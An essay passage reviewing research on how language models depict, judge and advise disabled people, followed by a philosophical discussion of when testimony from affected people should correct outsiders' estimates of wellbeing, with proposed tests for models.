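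Telling the model more about who is choosing may not be enough to fix this. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like money, risk and long life. Neither version made the model's choices noticeably more like the respondent's. Disability wasn't among these details, and it might matter more than they did. But the result is a reason for caution about the paper's suggestion that models could help researchers study people who are hard to survey. With severely disabled people who can't communicate, for example, researchers would have no answers to check the model against.

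The researchers in this study collected the model's choices before publishing the human results, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. The same precaution would be useful in measuring the insider share, because the best-known comparisons of insiders and outsiders are decades old. A model might recall their figures without being able to estimate satisfaction for a condition it hadn't read about. A better test would put new questions to people with each of several conditions, to people without them, and to a model before the human answers were published. It should include at least one condition, such as chronic pain, for which moving toward the insiders' answers means giving a lower estimate.

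## What models write when they speak as, or advise, disabled people

Models asked for a number tend to exaggerate how much poor health lowers life satisfaction, but their free text can understate the effect. A model asked to write as a disabled person often produces something relentlessly upbeat, even when the person it is portraying has depression.

### Upbeat posts by imaginary disabled people

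*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared social media posts that language models wrote as disabled people with posts from Reddit. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, all since replaced by newer ones. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person with a disability, or with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The model had to introduce itself and then do something such as describe its day or ask the community a question. The three models wrote 1,080 posts, 360 each. The 1,250 Reddit posts came from six forums, one on disability in general and one on each of the five conditions.

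A program classed each post as positive or negative based on its emotional words. It classed 96.4 percent of Gemini's posts and 99.7 percent of GPT-4o mini's as positive, with Mixtral's in between. It classed 53.1 percent of the Reddit posts as negative. A second program found signs of depression in almost half of the Reddit posts, but in 15 of Gemini's posts, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o mini's.

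The models erred most clearly in the posts they wrote as people with depression. Low mood is part of the condition, so these posts should have been gloomy whatever the Reddit posts were like. Each model wrote 60 of them. *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, a shorter 2025 paper by Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, reports that all the model posts in which the program found signs of depression came from this group. It therefore found no such signs in three quarters of Gemini's depression posts and nearly all of the other models', though it may have missed some. One of Mixtral's posts describes days when getting out of bed is hard and sadness comes without warning, but then turns to self-care and the resilience of the human spirit.

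When the prompt said only "a person", almost all the posts were also positive, with hikes, yoga and homemade pasta at sunset. But in all three models, the disabled personas' posts had a smaller share of words linked to joy and a larger share linked to sadness. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models associate disability with a more negative tone, even while idealizing it.

That conclusion is weak because the emotion dictionary behind it includes the words "disability", "blindness", "palsy" and "depression", so a post may look darker just because the writer names their condition. One in six of the disabled personas also had depression. The difference in subject matter is more convincing. Words such as "career", "productive", "festival" and "dinner" were more typical of the generic posts, while "inclusion", "advocate", "struggle" and "proud" were more typical of the disabled personas.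 The prompts caused some of this by naming a disability, but the result still resembles the focusing illusion, in that the disabled personas' posts focus on disability rather than everyday life.

### Whether the models are rosier than disabled people

Reddit posts are a poor guide to how satisfied disabled people are with their lives, so the comparison with them doesn't show that models portray disabled people as happier than they are.

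People often post when something has gone wrong, and "advice" was one of the words that distinguished the Reddit posts from the models'. The researchers also kept only posts whose writers mentioned their own disability, which would exclude a blind person's post about a film she enjoyed if it didn't mention her blindness. The depression forum supplied 204 of the 1,250 posts, but these can't explain the whole result. Even if all of them were negative, about 44 percent of the remaining posts would be too.

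The models and the Reddit users were also writing different kinds of text. People usually try to sound pleasant when they introduce themselves to strangers, but not when they ask how to appeal a benefits decision. A fairer comparison would use real people's introductions, or would have the models write the kind of post that people put on these forums. Counting emotional words can also misclassify a contented person's practical question about pain relief as negative.

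Clear unhappiness was much less common in surveys of disabled people than negative posts were on Reddit. So a model whose posts were less negative than Reddit's could be closer to what disabled people in general would say. But posts that are almost all positive are unlikely to match any real group of disabled people. Like the models' numerical predictions, their text varied far too little from person to person.

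### Praise that assumes a bad life

We have to look at a text's assumptions to find out what it implies about someone's quality of life, because positive words don't imply that a life is good. A sympathy card is full of words like "love", "strength" and "comfort", and a program that counts them would probably class it as cheerful.

Disabled people call a story "inspiration porn" when it uses them mainly to motivate nondisabled audiences. Such a story might praise a man with cerebral palsy for holding down a job or a blind woman for going out with friends. The praise makes sense only if the reader assumes that disability makes ordinary life a terrible struggle. The praise therefore expresses an outsider's prediction in positive words. The listener who admires a "supercrip" makes the same assumption.

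The models' posts fit this pattern fairly well. Words such as "inspire", "battle", "victory" and "determination" distinguished them from the Reddit posts. Bombieri and colleagues also noticed a common plot, in which the writer faces a challenge, grows through it and reaches acceptance. Posts by the generic personas mostly described a day instead.

GPT-4o mini gave lower life satisfaction ratings when it answered a survey as a disabled person, yet nearly all its posts as a disabled person were positive. Both results can come from the assumption that disabled people's lives are hard, since an uplifting post need not imply that those lives are easy or ordinary. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, describe a 2023 study by Gadiraju and colleagues in which models' writing about disability dwelt on sadness, loneliness and the wish to be "fixed", and also contained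 inspiration porn.

The evidence of a stereotype is that the models wrote about pride and resilience so often when the imaginary person was disabled, and much less often when the person wasn't. A single post of this kind wouldn't be evidence, because some disabled people do sincerely write about pride and resilience.

### Members of a group and outsiders imitating them

You can't tell from a text's tone whose view it reflects, because insiders and outsiders can both be cheerful. A better method is to compare models' answers with those of both groups, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) did in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked Americans from 16 demographic groups open questions, and asked other people to answer as if they belonged to those groups. They then measured which set the models' answers were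 closer to. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, all tested in mid-2023.

One of the groups was people with impaired vision. Asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). The same was true in 27 of 48 comparisons on two questions where group membership was relevant but not the subject, such as one about immigration. If the models' answers were equally close to both, chance would produce only about two such results in all 72 comparisons, although the comparisons aren't independent of one another.

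For example, when GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person with views on immigration might never think to say this, but a sighted person pretending to be blind easily might, because blindness is the only thing they know about the character.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens mostly to groups that other people often write about, which agrees with the mixture account of training. They also tested ADHD but don't list it among the groups that the models misportrayed, so the problem may not affect all disabilities equally. For race and gender, they found that prompting with a typical name instead of a label made the answers more like those of group members. This wouldn't work for blindness, because names don't reveal it.

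An important weakness of the result for impaired vision is that the group included colorblind people, while outsiders asked to imagine impaired vision probably thought of someone who can hardly see. If the models did too, they would resemble the outsiders partly because both had read the label in the same way. The study is still the most direct evidence here that a persona prompt can lead a model to imitate a group as an outsider would, though it covers what people write about their lives in general, not how satisfied they are.

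### How models rate ableist remarks

Models also judge what other people write, for example when a website uses them to remove abusive comments. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared models' judgments with those of 130 disabled and 60 nondisabled Americans. Models and people rated 200 comments, of which 175 were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). They rated from 1 to 10 how toxic (roughly, how rude or hurtful) and how ableist each comment was.

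Unlike the studies of life satisfaction, this study has ratings from insiders, outsiders and models for the same question. Insider shares can therefore be calculated, but they are rough because the insiders' and outsiders' averages differed by only about a point.

| Average for ableist comments | Toxicity | Insider share | Ableism | Insider share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 1 | 7.15 | 1 |
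| Nondisabled people | 6.01 | 0 | 6.19 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 0.3 | 7.73 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 0.5 | 8.23 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 0.8 | 7.34 | 1.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | −0.7 | 5.49 | −0.7 |

Disabled people's average ratings for toxicity and ableism were almost the same. GPT-4 and Claude rated the comments as more ableist than disabled people did, but less toxic. These models may have learned which remarks people call ableist without learning how much such remarks hurt. But the people in the study received definitions of both words and the models didn't, so the models may instead have used a narrower meaning of "toxic".

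The models did worst on insults that sound like compliments. Disabled raters gave a toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment telling someone to consider autism a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Disabled raters gave 8.40 to a comment praising someone's fashion sense "even though you can't see", and Gemini gave it 2.60. These were among the largest differences in the study, and each comment had only six or seven disabled raters on average. Still, they show how a model could write inspirational text that bothers disabled readers and then not detect the problem. In Bombieri and colleagues' study, Gemini wrote as an autistic person that "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". An autistic person might well say this about herself, but it means something different coming from a stranger or from a model speaking for her.

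The models also overrated the ableism of a comment explaining that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment's ableism at 1.33, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A website that relied on such ratings might delete disabled people's own testimony about prejudice.

Newer models may not do much better. Halevy and colleagues took 900 questions from tests of common-sense reasoning and looked for answers that would be wrong for someone with autism, long COVID or impaired vision. In one question, eating a light breakfast before work avoids a full stomach, but someone with long COVID might worry more about indigestion. At least one disabled annotator flagged about 15 percent of the questions. GPT-5 and two older models identified these questions little better than chance, and often worse. But even a perfect model would score poorly, because the annotators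 rarely agreed with one another. Both annotators with a given disability flagged the same question in under 1 percent of cases.

### Answers to everyday questions

Most disabled people who use a chatbot are asking for everyday help, not for it to impersonate them or rate insults. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models on 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support children's education at home, then repeated each question in nine versions that mentioned different kinds of disability.

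For each model, Panda and colleagues counted how often the answer to the disability version scored at least 5 percent worse. This happened in 50 to 62 percent of pairs for tone and in 47 to 61 percent for how favorably the answer described people. Even if the scores varied at random, nearly half the answers would get worse. The study did find statistically significant differences in average scores, so not all of this is noise, but the percentages don't show how large the differences were. Answers to a question about hearing impairment also tend to discuss difficulty more than answers to a question that doesn't mention an impairment, even when they are respectful.

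The practical mistakes are more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, suggested wheelchair accommodations for people with impaired vision, and screen readers, which read text aloud, for people with impaired hearing. A separate model judged each answer for accuracy and usefulness. Larger models generally did better on this measure, but not on tone or on how favorably they described people. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn facts about equipment from many sources but reproduce the most common attitudes toward disability.

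*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) had people with disabilities judge models' answers. Over 100 disabled people took part in workshops on the harms they had met when using AI. Researchers at Microsoft wrote 175 prompts from what they learned and gave them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four annotators with experience of disability judged the 525 answers, two to each answer, and a fifth person settled disagreements. They found 23.6 percent of the answers harmful. More than half of the prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer, so this isn't the rate an ordinary user would see. The rate on the harmless prompts was 13.9 percent.

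The harmful answers rarely contained insults. A deaf person who asked about careers got a list of jobs that deaf people can do. Someone afraid to leave the house asked what could go wrong and got a thorough list. Two programs for detecting toxic or hateful text flagged only 1 and 2 percent of the answers that annotators had found harmful. Such programs look for abuse, so developers who use them to decide whether a model treats disabled people well could miss pitying answers that contain no insults.

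Pity is also hard for people to identify. Annotators agreed barely more often than chance on whether answers to prompts about pity and glorification were harmful (0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kim and colleagues think this reflects real disagreement among disabled people, which seems plausible. "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" may comfort one person and annoy another. A developer can't fix this by asking one disabled person to approve the wording, though asking about facts, such as what deaf people do for a living, would be easier.

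### Advice on health, relationships and pregnancy

Advice can be politely worded and still rest on an assumption about someone's life. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examined 345,000 decisions by six models in social situations to see how they changed when the user disclosed being autistic. Most of the models treated autistic people as introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. Autistic people interviewed for the study noticed that the models tended to give them safe, conservative advice. If an autistic man asks whether to go on a date and a model replies that a quiet evening might suit him better, the model has used his diagnosis to guess what he wants.

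Advice can also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same clinical information about mental health cases, presented as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the person concerned. The recommendations differed, and many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation but gave the others simpler, more hedged advice. The same method would be useful for studying advice about physical disability. If a model told a surgeon that a patient with a spinal injury faced a poor quality of life but told the patient that many people live well with one, the patient would not see the estimate that might affect her treatment.

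That estimate matters most in decisions about whether to prolong a life or continue a pregnancy. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial proportion of questions designed to reveal bias, including questions about planning future care. But it examined ethnicity, age and diagnosis, not disability as such, so it is only indirect evidence about how models advise disabled people.

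Good medical knowledge isn't enough for prenatal advice. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, tested four recent models on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. All four got over 90 percent of the single-choice and true-or-false questions right. A model could score this well and still describe life with the disease bleakly or sentimentally. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) found that eight models often failed to cite relevant rules when advising on reproductive ethics, though they could recite the rules when asked directly. None did well on empathy. A model could likewise know about the disability paradox and not mention it to a pregnant woman who has just received a test result.

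Human advisers often leave out this information too. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* reports that parents want to know what life with a child with Down syndrome is like but often don't find out, and argues that they can't give informed consent to a decision without knowing. Inspiring stories from a model about special children wouldn't help them much, because they need to know how people with Down syndrome and their families describe their lives, including the hard parts, and how much those lives differ.

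## When testimony from those affected should correct outside judgement

Outsiders also misjudge people who aren't disabled. Most of us have opinions about what it is like to be held in a cold cell, live under a husband's control or have severe autism, but few of us have experienced any of these. Whether we should change our minds when someone with first-hand experience disagrees depends on the facts of each case.

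### What makes disability a good test

Four conditions make disability an unusually good case for testing whether someone learns from testimony.

1. Outsiders err in a known direction. They predict too low a quality of life with paraplegia or kidney failure, so a listener knows which way to move. The direction has to be established for each condition, since outsiders underrate how bad persistent pain is. If outsiders' errors went both ways, a listener who changed his estimate after hearing testimony might have learned something or might only have been swayed.

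2. Other measures can check what insiders say. The dialysis patients' descriptions of a typical week roughly matched the moods they recorded on handheld computers. Without such a check, two groups simply disagree, and siding with the insiders is a matter of trust.

3. Insiders have published a great deal. If they haven't, a listener who repeats the outsiders' view may never have come across anything else, and his mistake tells us nothing about how he treats testimony.

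4. Part of the question is factual. The average life satisfaction of people with paraplegia is a number that a listener can get right or wrong. If a question is purely about values, insiders can't be more accurate about it, and any reason to defer to them has to be a moral one, such as their right to make decisions about their own lives.

### Cold, fatigue and isolation

Legal definitions of torture usually depend on how severe the pain is, which somebody has to judge. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) tested whether this judgment depends on how the person making it feels at the time. In four experiments, people judged interrogation tactics that rely on cold, fatigue or isolation, some while feeling a mild version of the discomfort the tactic causes. Those who felt the discomfort were more likely than the others to call the tactic torture or to call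 it unethical.

This difference could arise because feeling cold leads people to exaggerate how bad extreme cold is, or because feeling warm leads them to underrate it. The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations and showed that the people who weren't in pain had made the error. Judges and officials are usually comfortable when they decide what counts as torture, so they are likely to set the threshold too high.

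Testimony from people who have been interrogated should lead outsiders to raise their estimate of the suffering involved. Someone who concluded from disability research that people in bad situations are generally better off than they look would badly underestimate it. One plausible reason for the difference is that many disabled people have years to get used to their condition, while interrogators choose tactics that are hard to get used to.

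Interrogation meets the four conditions less fully than disability does. The people in these experiments had felt only mild discomfort, so they knew more than the comfortable group but far less than a former detainee. Some former detainees have published accounts, but many never could. A detainee may also want the tactic condemned, just as an interrogator may want it allowed. Where the law should draw the line is also not a factual question, although how much a tactic hurts is.

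### Contentment under subjection

A wife who says she is satisfied but must ask permission to leave the house is a harder case. Amartya Sen's best-known example of this kind comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal.

In *Health*, a BMJ editorial, Sen (2002) distinguishes the "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, from the "external" view of doctors. He warns that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. As evidence, he compares the Indian states of Kerala, where people live longest but report a lot of illness, and Bihar, where people die younger and report less. Someone with little schooling and no doctor nearby may think that constant tiredness is normal.

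In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (2009), Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues tested this argument by comparing richer and poorer people within India. If deprivation kept people from noticing illness, poorer people should report less of it, but disadvantaged people rated their own health as worse. In other data from Bihar and Kerala, however, richer people report more chronic illness than poorer people do. Both findings could be true, because a poor woman can tell that she feels unwell but may need a doctor to tell her that she has diabetes. Her report would then be more reliable about how she feels than about which diseases she has.

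The same distinction applies to the wife. She is still the best authority on whether she is satisfied, but her satisfaction is much weaker evidence that she has enough to eat, that she is safe or that the arrangement is fair. Martha Nussbaum would judge her nutrition, her safety and the arrangement's fairness against a list of goods. Serene Khader, another philosopher who writes about adaptive preferences, warns aid workers against assuming that a woman who accepts a bad arrangement has stopped caring about her own interests. The wife may have accepted her husband's control of the money because the alternative was losing her home. An aid worker can find this out only by asking her, so testimony about the reasons for contentment can be strong evidence even where the contentment itself is weak evidence.

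We don't know whether outsiders tend to overestimate or underestimate such women's wellbeing. A visitor from a richer country might imagine constant misery, as people do with paraplegia, or might see smiling faces and assume that all is well. Published accounts are a poor guide too, because a woman who can't read or travel is unlikely to publish a memoir. A woman who has left such a marriage is more likely to publish one, and her account may be gloomier than average.

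### Autism and the question of who is an insider

People affected by a condition can also disagree with one another. Many autistic adults who campaign on their own behalf oppose the search for a cure, while some parents of severely affected children want one. In *Like Autism, Representation Falls on a Spectrum*, an editorial introducing a set of commentaries on the dispute, Elster and Parsi describe disagreement even over whether autism is a disorder.

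*Ethical Advocacy Across the Autism Spectrum* (McCoy, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the article that prompted the commentaries, proposed criteria for judging whether an unelected advocate legitimately represents a group. McCoy, Liu and colleagues find a common failing in organizations on both sides, which they call partial representation: an advocate claims to speak for all autistic people but represents only some of them. One of them, writing for Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2020), says the dispute comes down to whether parents or autistic self-advocates should decide for severely autistic people who can't speak for themselves. *Additional Challenges to Fair Representation*, a reply by an autistic author, welcomes the article's suggestions but describes further obstacles to representing everyone fairly.

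A mother who isn't autistic can give an insider's account of raising an autistic child but not of being one. An autistic lawyer can give an insider's account of her own autism. A shared diagnosis doesn't settle whether she is also an insider to the life of an autistic man who doesn't speak and needs constant care. That depends on whether they have the same condition in the relevant sense.

Both the lawyer and the mother are probably outsiders when it comes to how satisfied this man is, though each knows something useful. The lawyer may recognize from her own experience why a noisy supermarket makes him bite his hand, and his mother has seen him in supermarkets hundreds of times. This knowledge doesn't give either of them authority over whether he should have treatment that might make him less autistic. Research doesn't fill the gap, because comparatively few people with high support needs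 take part in it.

### Standpoint theory and its critics

Standpoint theory is the main philosophical account of why affected people might know more than outsiders. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, it began in the Hegelian and Marxist traditions. Marx held that workers are better placed than factory owners to see how owners exploit them, and feminist philosophers later made a similar argument about women and male power.

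Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides standpoint epistemology into three claims. The first is that people's social position shapes what they experience and so what they know. The second is that having little power can bring some advantages in knowledge. The third is that a standpoint, meaning a critical understanding of how power works, takes effort to achieve and doesn't come automatically with membership of a group. Toole gives the example of a contractor hired to make a city block accessible. The contractor is officially the expert, but someone who gets around the city with a disability probably knows more about which doorways and curbs cause trouble.

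Susan Hekman and Susan Haack object that the theory seems to need some feature that all members of a group share and nobody else has. This is a problem for applying it to disability, since a blind man and a woman with chronic pain may have little in common beyond the label. Another objection is that evidence should be open to everyone, so it's unclear how one group could have privileged access to it.

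Defenders can answer both objections by weakening the claim. Dror (2022), in *Is there an epistemic advantage to being oppressed?*, asks whether the advantage comes only from a tendency to have more relevant experience and motivation, or from lived experience that outsiders can never share. If it is only a tendency, some group members may lack it, and outsiders can acquire much of the same knowledge by listening and reading. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that outsiders who claim they can't understand other people's oppression are making an excuse for ignorance. That seems right about life satisfaction too, since a surgeon who had read the surveys could know more about average life satisfaction among people with paraplegia than a patient injured last month.

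The weaker claim is plausible but easy to apply to the wrong question. Standpoint theory is mainly about how oppression works. A wheelchair user has direct access to her own mood, so she doesn't need the theory to know that she has had a good week. When she says that missing ramps cause her more trouble than her legs do, she is making a claim about causes. Her experience gives her a lot of evidence for it, but she could still be wrong, as the dialysis patients were about how much their disease had lowered their mood.

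### Always deferring to insiders

One can let disabled people lead a campaign without believing everything they say about averages. The simplest rule for all these cases, always deferring to insiders, would require that belief. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, define deferring as recognizing that someone else is better placed to answer a question and accepting their judgment as your own. The Blog of the APA's *Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (2024) quotes an advocate for autistic people who says that anyone acting for a group has "an obligation to defer to the leadership of the people who are directly affected", but the advocate is talking about who should lead policy and goes on to ask only that policymakers consult the group.

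Deferring to the people affected is a good way to form beliefs about how satisfied people with paraplegia are with their lives. It also improves on a comfortable judge's view of how much cold hurts, though it would leave former detainees to decide what the law should count as torture. It fails badly in the case of the contented wife if the listener takes her acceptance as proof that nothing is wrong. It cannot be applied to the autism dispute until someone has decided who the insiders are.

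In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, Liam Kofi Bright argues that under conditions common in real oppression, we should defer to the majority view among the oppressed. He draws on a theorem by the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. If nine people each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 73 percent of the time. With 101 people, this rises to about 98 percent. But if each person has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of nine will be right just 27 percent of the time, and adding people lowers that further. This might happen in a village where everyone learned the same lesson about a wife's duties. With autism, the majority view could also override the views of people who had no way to express them.

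In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò points out that the insiders we hear from are rarely typical. A journalist who wasn't Black offered him a story about Black life because she thought he had the relevant experience, but he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighborhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been talking. Disabled people who publish essays have also been selected by universities, agents and editors, so deferring to them may mean deferring to the most successful members of the group.

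Tilton and Toole add that someone who merely defers doesn't learn why the judgment is correct, and so can't apply the reasoning to other cases. A doctor who accepted on authority that life with paraplegia is usually good wouldn't know whether to expect the same of blindness or chronic back pain. Tilton and Toole recommend that listeners give affected people's testimony special weight and ask for the reasons behind it.

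### Giving every voice equal weight

The opposite rule is to treat insiders and outsiders alike. The best case for it is what Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, calls the epistemic diversity thesis. A varied group can do better than a uniform one, even if nobody decides which members know best, because its members are less likely to share the same biases and together have access to more evidence.

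This is a good reason to hear from everyone, but not to average what they say. Suppose 95 outsiders guess that people with paraplegia rate their lives at 4, and five people with paraplegia say 7. The average is 4.15, so the insiders barely affect it. Giving the two groups equal weight produces 5.5, which is still much too low if the insiders are right. Averaging cancels out biases only when they run in different directions, and outsiders' biases about paraplegia mostly run in the same direction.

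Counting voices would be just as unhelpful about interrogation, where few people have experienced the tactics. In the wife's case, it would give the husband's opinion of her welfare as much weight as her own, although he benefits from the arrangement. It looks fairest in the autism dispute, where both the parents and the self-advocates get a hearing, but the man most affected gets no weight because he can't speak.

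### Deferring in proportion to accuracy

A listener could instead weight each source by how accurate it has been on the question at hand. Suppose insiders' estimates of average satisfaction typically miss by 1 point and outsiders' by 3, and their errors are independent. The best weights are then proportional to one over the square of each error, so insiders get nine times the weight of outsiders. If insiders say 7 and outsiders say 4, the combined estimate is 6.7. A listener who also knew that outsiders usually guess about 3 points too low could correct their 4 to 7 before averaging.

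Often nobody knows how accurate a source has been. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post about where to look for evidence of oppression, argues that if all we know about two people is that one belongs to an oppressed group, we should ask that person, who is more likely to know. If we also know about their experiences, incentives and the people they talk to, we should rely mostly on that, because group membership was only a substitute for it. By this standard, the autistic lawyer's experience of noise matters more than her diagnosis.

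This rule gives the best answers in most cases here. It supports the insiders about paraplegia and the people in pain about cold. It lets a listener believe the wife about her mood while relying on a clinic for her blood count. It also suggests a way to make progress in the autism dispute. The mother and the lawyer could each predict what will calm the man in the supermarket, and other people could see who is right more often.

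Its weakness is that someone has to check the predictions, and nobody can yet check what matters most about the man's life. The people who do the checking may also have an interest in the result. Táíwò discusses the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discolored, foul-smelling tap water soon after the city changed its source in 2014. The state's environmental department had fifty trained scientists and insisted that the water was safe, but it left two contaminated samples out of its report. A listener who judged accuracy by credentials would have believed the department. The residents couldn't measure the lead in their water themselves, but they found scientists who could, and the tests supported the residents. Where insiders have no such allies, listeners who demand demonstrated accuracy may end up ignoring them.

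### What a good result on disability would show about a model

If a language model correctly estimated the life satisfaction of people with paraplegia and several similar conditions, that would be evidence that it doesn't give every writer's view equal weight, at least if outsiders wrote most of its training text. It wouldn't show whether the model had learned to defer to people with these conditions or to favor accurate sources. A model that had merely learned in post-training to speak well of disabled lives would also pass this test.

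Questions about conditions that insiders rate worse than outsiders do, such as chronic pain, can expose a model that merely speaks well of disabled lives, because it would rate those conditions too favourably. Questions about solitary confinement or cold cells would also help show whether the model had learned something about testimony or only a rule that people are happier than they look. But a model that always deferred to insiders would do well on all of these questions.

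To test whether a model simply defers to people with a condition or has learned when they are accurate, researchers need a question that those people get wrong. In the dialysis study, patients seem to have overestimated how good their mood would have been without kidney disease. A model that simply defers would repeat that overestimate. A model that has learned where patients are reliable would match their reports of their present mood, but its estimate of their mood without kidney disease would be closer to the measured mood of healthy people. The test would need new data of the same kind.

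Even a model that passed this test might handle subjection badly. A researcher could describe to the model a woman who has no money of her own and says she is happy, then ask separately how satisfied she is and whether she has reason to complain. If the model answers the second question by repeating its first answer, it is treating satisfaction as all that matters in a good life, which correct estimates about paraplegia would not have revealed.
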